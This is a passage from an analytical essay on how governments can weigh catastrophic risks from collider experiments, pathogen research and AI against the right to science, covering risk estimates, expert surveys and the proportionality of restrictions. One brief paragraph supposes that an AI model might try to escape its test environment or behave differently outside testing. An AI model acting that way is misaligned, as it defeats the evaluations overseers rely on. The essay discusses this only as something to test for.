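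Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred to compare the risk with that of a large asteroid wiping out humanity, which is around 10⁻⁹ a year. Under this "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die naturally. He is right that one danger doesn't justify another. But his own standard is very hard to meet, because almost no observation can exclude a risk of 10⁻¹⁵. A regulator who adopted his standard would still have to rely on physicists' theories.

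### Arguments from survival

CERN's Large Hadron Collider mostly collides protons, which are much more common in cosmic rays than gold nuclei. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice and colleagues calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the collider's whole programme of collisions about 100,000 times on Earth, and about 10³¹ times in the visible universe. They concluded that there was no danger, but gave no probability. Johnson reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at a conference of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰.

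The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems that planet-destroying disasters are rare. Even if they were common, anyone able to ask about them would live on a planet that had escaped by luck. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, called this a source of false security. The survival of other planets and old stars is better evidence, because we could have survived their destruction. But it isn't evidence against vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, because the collapse would spread at the speed of light and nobody could see it before it reached them.

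Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to estimate the risk of catastrophes such as vacuum decay. If vacuum decay were frequent, they argued, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. They derived an upper limit of one natural catastrophe per billion years. They read the Brookhaven report as showing that nature produces dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do, so they put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year.

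Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the argument contained a "fundamental error". If a catastrophe can destroy a planet only after it forms, planets that form late are as likely to survive a given time as planets that form early, so the Earth's age is not evidence of how likely such a catastrophe is. His objection holds for strangelets and black holes but is weaker for vacuum decay, which would destroy a region of space whether or not it contained planets. He also pointed out that the factor of 1,000 falls to 10 under the Brookhaven report's most cautious assumptions.

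### The chance that the analysis is wrong

RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the gap in its safety case. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use this episode to support the point, which Bostrom also makes, that for very small risks the chance of a flaw in the analysis may exceed the calculated risk. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

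P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report estimates only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. It leaves out the second half of the formula, which is the risk that remains because the argument may be flawed.

Dar and colleagues' argument about exploding stars has around 30 steps. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%. Nobody knows how likely a disaster would be if there were a mistake, and the added risk depends heavily on that probability. If it is one in 10,000, for example, the possibility of error adds a risk of 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is fifteen times the limit they calculated and amounts to about 1,800 expected deaths. If it is only one in 10 million, the added risk is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which hardly changes the result.

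There is better evidence about how often scientists make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they checked every paper as closely as the top journals do. They distinguish mistakes in the background theory, in the model that applies it and in the calculation. The American physicists who tested the Castle Bravo bomb in 1954 understood the theory and knew the stakes were high, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

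Ord and colleagues apply this to CERN. They suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. For the risk to be acceptable, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed must then be below 0.15%. They consider it "overly bold" to assume this without a further argument, and conclude that the safety report should not be the last word.

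This is too pessimistic about the collider. A flaw in the safety case would not make a black hole more likely to form, and several other speculations would also have to be true for one to destroy the Earth. Ord and colleagues themselves praise the case for combining separate arguments. Besides the arguments about evaporation and dense stars, it includes the argument that stable black holes should keep an electric charge, which would have stopped them inside the Earth long ago. If three arguments were independent and each had a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. Arguments that share some of the same physics offer less protection.

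When Ord presented the idea, Mangano objected that one could apply a one in 1,000 chance of error "to everything", according to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. Ord answered that it matters only for experiments that could end humanity, since people can repair other mistakes. The paper gives a better answer. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe, but without a plausible way for it to destroy the world, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The chance of error therefore counts against an experiment only if someone can identify a specific mechanism for disaster. German judges asked for much the same thing when they rejected the case against CERN.

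### Two estimates of a laboratory pandemic

Estimates for pathogen research start with real accidents. During the US funding pause, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimated the risk of making a contagious, lethal flu virus in a biosafety level 3 laboratory, the second-highest level of containment. US records included four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year. Based on models, the paper put the chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrollable outbreak at 5% to 60%. Multiplying these gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year.

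They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. From this they estimated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The article gives the smallest pandemic as 2 million deaths, which appears to be a slip for 20 million, because the inputs multiply to about 17 million and only 20 million fits an expected toll of 2,000. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes a summary that repeats the 2 million. The slip doesn't affect the article's conclusion, but it is the kind of mistake Ord and colleagues had in mind.

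Fouchier, whose laboratory had made one of the bird flu viruses, started from the same records. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he concluded that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. His upper figure is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The table shows where the difference comes from.

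| Fouchier's change | Reduces the risk by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Count only viral infections: fewer than one, instead of four of any kind | 4 |
| Count the 10 people with access to his laboratory, instead of an average laboratory's 34 | 3.4 |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination of staff, 65% effective | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure, 80% effective | 5 |
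| Infected staff shed less virus because of the vaccine and drugs | 100 |
| Quarantine | 100 |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 |

Three of these factors are round numbers (10, 100 and 100), and together they lower the estimate by a factor of 100,000. Fouchier said he had assumed the factor of 10 because nobody had measured how much such precautions help.

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of 10 and the factor for quarantine arbitrary. From clinical data, they estimated that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less contagious, not 100 times. They also thought Fouchier was counting some precautions twice, since many workers in the original records already had vaccines and prompt treatment. Even with no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, by a standard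 statistical rule the true rate could be as high as 3 divided by 2,044, or about 0.15%, which is close to the original 0.2%.

Their strongest point is that accidents can bypass the safeguards. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory, believing it was harmless. Quarantine and vaccination in Rotterdam would not help if someone in another building opened a dangerous sample sent there by mistake. An unexpected accident like this is much more likely than one calculated to happen once in 33 billion years.

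Fouchier is right that an average overstates the risk from an unusually careful laboratory, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agree that assessors should give credit for extra safeguards. He also argued that a virus adapted to ferrets might spread poorly among people. But if ferrets are a poor guide to people, the experiments are also less useful for predicting pandemics.

The US government commissioned a risk and benefit assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which reported in 2016. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in this kind of research in the United States would cause a global pandemic. If ten American laboratories did such work, Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures would imply 0.1% to 1%, so Gryphon's estimate is lower than theirs but vastly higher than Fouchier's. Gryphon considered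 deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents, so the paper doubles the figure. It then multiplies by four, assuming that three-quarters of the research happens abroad, which gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year.

Estimates of the risk of misuse are the least reliable. Researchers can count at least a few infections in accident records, but they have no comparable record of people who considered stealing a virus and decided against it.

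### What experts believe about AI

Estimates of the risk of human extinction by AI come from asking people, because no comparable accident record exists. In one of the largest surveys, in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5%. Others answered a narrower question, about the same outcome arising because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%.

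The 10% estimate is for a narrower event than the 5% estimate, and a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Mentioning a loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine. A regulator should therefore not treat the difference between 5% and 10% as meaningful. Both questions also combine extinction with a loss of power that people might survive. Amodei's estimate of about 25%, which the nonprofits quote in their lawsuit, is for an even vaguer outcome.

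In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. This was about eight times the 0.38% given by superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting shorter-term events. The participants debated for months, with prizes for persuasive arguments, but their estimates still did not converge. The superforecasters' record on questions that resolve within a year or two may not carry over to the end of the century, and people who choose to work on a danger may be inclined to see it as large.

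In a survey of 111 AI experts published in 2025, Severin Field found that they fell into two groups, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. In all, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least worried were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. This may be because learning about the risks makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to read about them.

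Experts have made similar guesses about the risk from engineered pandemics. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports that participants at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk put the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100 at 2%. Ord later put the chance of an existential catastrophe from one within a century at 3%. The conference survey was informal, and its participants had chosen to attend a meeting about catastrophes.

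*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that imprecise and contested probabilities are normal in risk management, and that people have to work with them when doing nothing is itself a choice. It also gives the usual reply to the problem of fanaticism, which is that the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny". But the researchers in the surveys judged AI as a whole over many decades, and a regulator usually has to decide about one model or one line of research. Nobody can work out from a 5% answer how much stopping a particular training run would reduce the danger.

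### Deciding without a reliable number

A regulator can sometimes decide without estimating the risk. Imperiale and Casadevall suggest starting with the importance of the scientific question. If public health officials need to know whether a particular animal virus could spread between mammals, an experiment to find out may be worth some risk. Giving HIV a new way to spread would answer no important medical question, so a regulator can refuse to allow it. This approach works well when a question is clearly important or clearly unimportant, but most disputed experiments are in between, and the scientists proposing them nearly always believe their questions are important.

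Comparing two ways of answering the same question is also easier than measuring the danger of either. Lipsitch and Inglesby want funders to compare a dangerous experiment with other uses of the same money, such as safer laboratory studies or better vaccines.

When there is no good substitute, the regulator can check whether the disagreement affects the decision. Removing Fouchier's three round numbers from his calculation raises the estimated chance of a pandemic from his laboratory to between one in 4 million and one in 300,000 a year. With Lipsitch and Inglesby's death tolls, corrected for the slip, this means roughly 4 to 4,000 expected deaths a year. That range is probably too high, because his laboratory's precautions must reduce the risk somewhat. Still, a regulator who would refuse permission at 4 expected deaths a year could demand evidence for those three numbers and ignore the rest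 of the dispute.

Many laboratories don't routinely test their workers' blood for unnoticed infections, and Lipsitch and Inglesby say that reporting systems are often inadequate or absent. Regular testing and compulsory reporting would replace some guesses with measurements, with little disruption to research. Low counts would need careful interpretation at first, because a laboratory that reports no accidents may be safe or may not be looking for them.

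Kent wanted governments to agree on an acceptable risk well before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and to include experts with no stake in the experiment. Otherwise scientists can calculate the risk first and then declare it small enough. Ord and colleagues would add a "red team" of experts who try to show that the experiment is dangerous and a "blue team" that tries to assess the risk objectively, with the teams taking turns criticizing each other's work. This process would probably have caught the "comfortable margin of error" before the Brookhaven report reached the public.

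For AI, the regulator can ask narrower questions than those in the surveys, such as whether a model helps amateurs make a virus or tries to escape its test environment. Developers can test for such behavior before release. A bad result would be evidence about that particular model, though a good one would not prove it safe, because the test might be flawed or the model might behave differently elsewhere. The surveys give a government good reason to require such tests, but much weaker grounds for banning a specific experiment.

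## What restrictions do to science, and what surveys say

To pass a proportionality test, a restriction must do more good than harm. Some of the harm can be measured from records of scientists' papers, grants and jobs. Economists usually compare scientists affected by a restriction with similar scientists who were not, and check whether the gap between the two groups changed after the restriction began, a method called difference-in-differences. Its main weakness is that anything else that happened to only one group at the same time will look like an effect of the restriction.

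### Rules on dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, faxed false credentials to a supplier of microbes and ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone. No law forbade him to have them, and he pleaded guilty only to wire fraud. Congress responded by regulating the shipment of certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it required laboratories that kept select agents to register, tighten security and have their staff vetted.

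Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, studied how research on anthrax and Ebola changed after 2002. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules do not cover. The table shows their figures for papers published per million dollars of funding, as Morse (2015) gives them in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*

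| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

If costs would otherwise have risen as they did for *Klebsiella*, something else made anthrax papers 3.7 times as expensive and Ebola papers 1.5 times. The rules probably explain some of this. Scientists told Elizabeth Casman, one of Dias's co-authors, that they were spending research money on guards, walls and security cameras. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, the US Army virologist Lisa Hensley recalls getting into her high-security laboratory within about a month in 1998. By 2010 newcomers were waiting six to nine months, although some of the delay came from the Army's own rules.

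Morse doubts that the rules explain the whole increase, because experiments on animals in high-security laboratories are expensive and Dias and colleagues did not account for the type of research. Morse worked for the agency that enforces the rules and co-chaired the committee that designed their original framework, but the objection is sound. Funding also rose sharply after the attacks, and new money may pay for buildings and training years before it leads to papers.

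More scientists at more institutions published more papers on Ebola and anthrax, though authors also left the field faster than before. Collaboration between American and foreign scientists increased on Ebola but fell in anthrax studies that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The decline is a bad sign because such studies pose little danger and the rules were mainly meant for laboratories that keep the dangerous strains.

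The benefits are much harder to measure. Morse cites a review of 727 incident reports from 2004 to 2010, none of which involved a theft. In 3,412 shipments, laboratories had one confirmed loss, a fungus that the FBI concluded had been destroyed at a shipping facility. But there are no comparable records from before the rules, so nobody can tell how many thefts they prevented. An attack that never happened leaves no record, and neither does a pandemic that the funding pause may have prevented. A fall from 17 papers to 3 is obvious within a decade, so a government that counts only what it can observe will see the drawbacks of such rules and miss most of the benefits.

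### Withholding money

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. The policy was based on moral objections to destroying embryos rather than on safety concerns, but like the later US restrictions on virology, it did not restrict privately funded work.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counted how often scientists in the United States and elsewhere cited 16 important early stem cell papers. It did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both fields had their breakthroughs in the United States in 1998, but the policy affected only stem cells. The paper estimates that American stem cell research fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. The shortfall was about 59% in 2002 and 2003 and averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007, though by 2007 it was no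 longer statistically significant.

The top 25 American universities caught up almost completely, while other institutions recovered only in part. Among the top universities, Harvard raised private money for a stem cell institute and kept its work physically separate from federally funded research. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues also held up better than papers by Americans alone.

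Furman and colleagues concede that uncertainty about the policy may have caused some of the decline, since it began in 2001. The policy also provided the first federal money for this research, so scientists lost only funding they had hoped for. Countries such as Singapore and Israel were supporting the field, which would have reduced the American share anyway. The comparison with RNA interference corrects for the general spread of science around the world, but not for the extra support other governments gave to stem cell research.

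The recovery was good news for patients hoping for treatments, but someone trying to prevent a pandemic would see a similar recovery in banned virology as a failure, because the dangerous work would have continued with private money or moved abroad. Studies like this one count every missing paper as a loss, but stopping certain papers may be the purpose of a safety rule. The relevant loss is the harmless or useful research that disappears with them, which can't be determined from the total number of missing papers.

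Recovery also depends on finding another funder. In *Retreating from Science*, Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) studied what happened after the US military, a dominant funder, withdrew much of its support for university research in the 1970s. No law forbade the research, but universities suffered lasting damage. They lost scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Young scientists with military funding were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many moved to industry.

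Secrecy can drive researchers away too. During the Second World War, the US government issued secrecy orders for sensitive patents. Bhaven Sampat told a workshop that the orders kept technologies out of public view for a time, but that companies also moved their research out of the restricted fields (National Academies, *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education*, 2025). This is one of the few cases where a researcher has measured both a restriction's intended effect and a side effect.

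### Investigating scientists

The best recent data on how restrictions affect science come from a campaign against espionage. In 2018 the US Department of Justice began the China Initiative, and NIH began investigating scientists who had not disclosed foreign support. The campaign is relevant because laws on dangerous research would also need investigators, disclosure forms and penalties. However, neither measure was a safety rule, and most scientists with Chinese colleagues remained free to work with them.

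*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries. After 2018, the first group's output of biomedical papers fell by about 2% relative to the second group's, and citations to those papers fell by about 10%.

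The pandemic began soon afterwards and may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries. But the decline started in 2019, and it was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money. The drop in citations is harder to interpret than the drop in papers, because a working paper described in Fortune (2024) found a steep decline in how often Chinese scientists cited American research. Some of the affected Americans may therefore have lost Chinese readers without doing worse science.

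Funding and careers also suffered. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) matched 6,926 American scientists who had Chinese co-authors with 13,685 who had other foreign co-authors. After the tensions began, those with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the others. By the end of 2021, 92% of them were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others. Many switched topics, which on average reduced their losses. Switching did not clearly protect junior scientists or those of Asian descent, and in the most politically sensitive fields, those who switched lost even more.

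Scientists in China were harmed too. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, found that citations to researchers in China who had worked with Americans fell by 6% compared with those who had worked with Europeans. The study cannot separate the effects of the China Initiative from those of the NIH investigations, which began the same year. None of these studies measures how much espionage the campaign prevented, so they cannot show whether it was worthwhile.

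In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities and found that 42% were afraid to do research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them, and most of this group feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. The respondents were not a random sample, and Xie and colleagues warn that the survey probably exaggerates the harm, since frightened scientists had more reason to answer. Relatively few scientists had returned to China.

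A safety rule with severe penalties could have a similar effect. Under the 2026 US policy, a virologist who could lose years of federal funding for a mistake might avoid any research close to the policy's definition, even if officials would have allowed it.

### Avoiding research that is still allowed

Self-censorship is difficult to study because a scientist who drops an idea early leaves no record of it. For *Forbidden Knowledge* (2005), Joanna Kempner and colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at leading American university departments, in fields from genetics to sociology. Nearly half felt constrained by formal rules, but many thought informal pressure affected them more. Some learned that a subject was off limits only when activists, journalists or colleagues attacked them for studying it. The interviews can show how scientists come to avoid a subject, but there were too few to measure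 how common this is.

Kempner later studied scientists after critics had publicly condemned their NIH grants as a waste of money. NIH defended the grants and cancelled none. Even so, about half of the 82 scientists who answered the survey in *The Chilling Effect* (2008) said they now removed controversial words from their grant applications, and a quarter had dropped whole topics. The survey had no comparison group, and upset scientists may have been more likely to respond. But if the numbers are roughly right, public criticism can end research that the government is still willing to fund.

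In early 2025, news reports revealed that US agencies were screening grant documents for words such as "women" and "climate crisis". *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) uses 28,081 economics working papers, which are released before journal review, rather than scientists' own accounts. It compares economists at American universities that depend heavily on federal money with those at universities that depend on it less.

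The share of papers that used flagged words to discuss gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points more at the dependent universities than at the others. The decline also appeared in papers without federal funding, which suggests that the economists were censoring themselves. About half of the decline came from papers mainly about one of these subjects, so the economists were changing their research topics as well as their wording.

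The effect is small and somewhat fragile. When Rohner and colleagues followed individual authors and classified them only by their own university, the effect shrank to 1.2 points and was not statistically significant. It also disappeared when they counted every use of a flagged word, whatever the context. The government was discouraging research on certain subjects for political reasons, so virologists might react differently to a safety rule they considered reasonable.

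Colleagues can also discourage research. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (2023) cites surveys in which 9% to 25% of academics, and 43% of PhD students, supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who reported controversial findings. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, conservative professors reported censoring themselves more than liberal ones did. These surveys concern conclusions about subjects such as race and sex, where people fear for their reputations. They provide little evidence about whether a biologist would abandon an experiment because it might start a pandemic.

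### What oversight scientists accept

In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of researchers who work with dangerous pathogens agreed that the government should regulate select agents. They considered the background check the most effective part of the rules, but many worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. In an earlier survey, from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of respondents said they had used research funds for security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules affected their collaborations.

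The 93.4% figure probably overstates support among all the scientists the rules affected, because people who found the rules unbearable could leave the field, and several prominent researchers publicly did. Those who stayed had already paid for the upgrades and learned the procedures. Their support for rules that let them continue their work also does not mean they would accept a ban.

In a 2009 survey of life scientists by the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, respondents were more willing to accept limits on who could obtain dangerous organisms than on what scientists could publish. Most preferred codes of conduct and professional responsibility to compulsory government rules. About 15% had already changed how they worked because of concerns about misuse, for example by avoiding certain projects. Fewer than a quarter of the people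 invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

These preferences are useful to a government designing rules, because scientists are more likely to report accidents and unexpected results under a system they consider fair. They are weaker evidence of what is safe enough, because restrictions burden the scientists surveyed, while most of the people an escaped virus could kill are not scientists.

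### What the public wants

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults that the AP-NORC Center conducted in late September. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% said it was developing too slowly. Majorities of both parties chose "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, which is too small to account for the overall majority.

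Fear of catastrophe is also common. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, which Our World in Data included in a November comparison of surveys, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That figure measures worry rather than estimated probability, since someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could reasonably be very concerned.

Neither result shows that people consent to a particular restriction. People who think AI is moving too fast may be thinking of jobs, data centres or chatbots for children, and may want anything from safety tests to a complete ban. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of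 promoting innovation. Many people must therefore want both, but the pollsters did not ask which they would give up if they had to choose.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, asked a more direct question in a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults. In that poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should develop it at all. This is much closer to support for a ban. But people can easily agree that a dangerous technology should be safe first when the question mentions no drawbacks. Support might fall if they also had to accept the measures in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, such as monitored computers and a ban on publishing some research. A good poll would describe a specific restriction, its likely drawbacks and a milder alternative.

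A good survey on research restrictions would also ask who should enforce them. Only 31% of adults in the AP-NORC poll approved of how President Trump was handling AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. A person can want AI research to slow down without wanting the current government to decide which experiments may go ahead.

Even if a clear majority supported a specific ban, that would not show the ban was lawful, because rights also limit what majorities can do. Polls can help show that the public values safety, which matters when a court weighs a restriction's benefits, but they are not evidence that a milder measure would fail.

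## Which restrictions can pass the human rights test

### An ethics of risk within human rights law

Silja Voeneky, a professor of international law at Freiburg who has sat on the German Ethics Council, has studied how risk-focused ethics can fit into human rights law. In a 2015 outline, she considered an international declaration that would combine duties to reduce catastrophic risk with human rights. Her model was UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics, whose 28 articles do something similar for medicine. She thought the new declaration might include utilitarian principles, but only those compatible with human rights law. According to the University of Freiburg's page on the project, ethical principles would fill gaps in the law, as long as they were justified and coherent with the international legal order.

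Much of risk-focused ethics would meet this condition. A government could still follow Bostrom's advice to prioritise preventing extinction when choosing which vaccines and safety research to fund, and to develop defences before the technologies they guard against. But it could not forbid all research until scientists proved it harmless, because the state must justify the limits it imposes. It also could not make everyone wear a camera just because one person might build a weapon.

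In *Key Elements of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Vöneky (2020) fears that cost-benefit reasoning would become the only standard for new rules. This worries her because nobody can quantify the chance that criminals will misuse AI, or the eventual benefits of basic research. If a regulator leaves out whatever can't be quantified, the result depends on which side has figures. She still wants regulators to compare risks and benefits as far as they rationally can, but as one of several steps in the proportionality test.

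Voeneky's *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018) discusses technologies that might kill everyone or most people. According to Voeneky and Neuman's introduction to *Human Rights, Democracy, and Legitimacy in a World of Disorder*, she concludes that human rights already oblige states to assess and reduce such risks in proportion to how probable and severe they are.

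In the 2020 paper, she also proposes that states should consider dangers over about the expected lifetime of a child born today, which is more than 70 years in many countries, because human rights protect individuals and not humanity as such. On this view, a regulator would ignore Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives but would have to consider a danger that might not appear until the 2090s.

Vöneky sets no minimum probability in that paper and doesn't work out which restrictions a given danger would justify, so a government that agreed with her completely would still have to decide between, for example, a licence and a ban. She leaves states wide discretion, as long as their measures are not ineffective. She also notes that the United States has not accepted that the right to life in the ICCPR includes a duty to protect people from private interference.

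### Assessment, review and funding

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights has stated the conditions for limiting research, but its general comment does not apply them to particular measures against catastrophic risk, so assessing each measure requires some inference. To keep the comparison simple, suppose that a parliament has authorized each measure by law to prevent a pandemic or similar disaster. Each measure then has a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and whether it is lawful depends on the later steps of the test.

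Mandatory risk assessment is the easiest restriction to defend, because scientists can still do the work and the state probably needs the information to meet its own duty to protect life. The main doubt is whether it works, since a virologist assessing her own project has an interest in finding it safe. Outside experts could read the assessments of the riskiest projects and audit a random sample of the rest. An assessment also doesn't commit the government to anything stricter. *Prudent Precaution* (Health Council of the Netherlands, 2008) describes precaution as a careful and transparent way of handling uncertainty that need not end in a ban.

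Prior review causes delay, and reviewers may reject a project because they dislike the research question. The law should therefore require them to give written reasons based on safety within a fixed period. A missed deadline could reasonably count as permission to publish a political pamphlet, but that rule would be reckless for research on a contagious virus. If reviewers miss the deadline in a virus case, it should go to a court or a second panel.

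The choice of reviewers matters too. Vöneky criticizes the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for drafting its 2019 principles on AI with a 50-member group that included IBM, Microsoft, Google and Facebook. She would ask independent experts, company experts and civil society groups for separate recommendations and then compare them. A review panel could also gather and compare separate recommendations for a few very dangerous projects.

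It is hard to show that the test applies to funding conditions, because no scientist has a right to a grant. But the UN committee presumes that backward steps in a state's support for science, including policy changes that reduce international collaboration, are unlawful unless the state can show that they are necessary and proportionate. If a country that had ratified the ICESCR copied NIH's 2025 suspension, which covered even unfunded collaborations, it might have to justify the suspension. A condition limited to the dangerous project would be easier to justify. The penalty for breaking the condition should also depend on fault, so that a laboratory doesn't lose years of grants over an honest mistake.

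### Licences and limits on publication

Whether a licensing scheme is proportionate depends largely on where the government sets the threshold. A licence to keep a listed pathogen affects few people, and they know when they need one. Computing power is also easy to measure, but a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of 81 over four years to cover equally capable models, and many university groups might then need licences.

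Parliament could require officials to justify each lower threshold in public. It should also entitle anyone who meets the published safety conditions to a licence, because officials could otherwise impose a ban by refusing every application.

A government must meet a stricter test to justify limits on publication, and it often cannot show that they would work, since scientists can post manuscripts online. Removing a few details is easier to defend, especially if they are withheld only until a treatment exists, as with the botulinum sequence, and if vetted researchers can still obtain them.

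The published version should also tell the public enough to debate the danger. *Look before you leap* quotes the UN committee's call for participation and transparency in controversial cases so that society can decide "whether or not the risks are acceptable". People cannot make that decision if the government conceals that an experiment took place.

### Stopping the work

A moratorium is easier to justify than a permanent ban because it is supposed to end, so the most likely problem is how long it lasts. The US funding pause of 2014, for example, lasted three years. A better law would set an end date, specify what scientists would have to show before work could resume, and let them apply for exemptions as soon as it took effect. The UN committee already requires that backward steps in support for science last only as long as necessary.

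A permanent ban on a line of inquiry is the hardest measure to defend, because it limits the content of research and may destroy the core of the right. A ban on studying whether mirror bacteria could survive in soil would probably fail, since scientists can study much of that question without making the organism. A ban on making mirror bacteria would be more likely to pass, but the government would have to show that neither a sealed laboratory nor a weakened organism would be safe enough. Scientists should also be able to ask an independent body to reconsider the ban if new evidence appears.

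### Watching researchers

A government that restricts research has to find out whether scientists comply. When inspectors check freezers, DNA orders or the logs of large training runs, they mostly learn about the work. If they read scientists' messages or track their movements, they also interfere with privacy, which Article 17 of the ICCPR and Article 8 of the European Convention protect. The government then has to explain why monitoring the materials would not be enough. Governments that joined the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted would find this difficult, because officials might track where thousands of AI researchers work.

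After the attacks of 11 September 2001, police across Germany ran a similar search of personal records, including those of university students, for possible "sleeper" terrorists. The Federal Constitutional Court (2006) ruled by six votes to two that the lower courts had been wrong to approve the search in the case before it. Because such a search affects many people whom nobody suspects, the court required specific facts pointing to a danger to life, liberty or the security of the state, and held that a general fear of terrorism was not enough.

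By this reasoning, the police could not search every virologist's email just because one of them might someday make a weapon, but they could investigate a laboratory whose virus stocks did not match its records.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2016) ruled that the authorities may reuse information from bugged homes and hacked computers for a new purpose only if the signs of danger would also have justified such surveillance for that purpose. A similar rule for research would stop officials who had collected data to prevent a pandemic from using it in a visa dispute.

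*A Duty to Protect from Science?* argues that states may guard sensitive research against theft, but not in arbitrary or discriminatory ways. It cites the China Initiative as an example to avoid, because the authorities attributed illegal motives to scientists based on their ethnicity or heritage. Officials searching for bioterrorists could easily do the same, and would probably overlook anyone who did not fit the profile.

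### When extinction is on the scale

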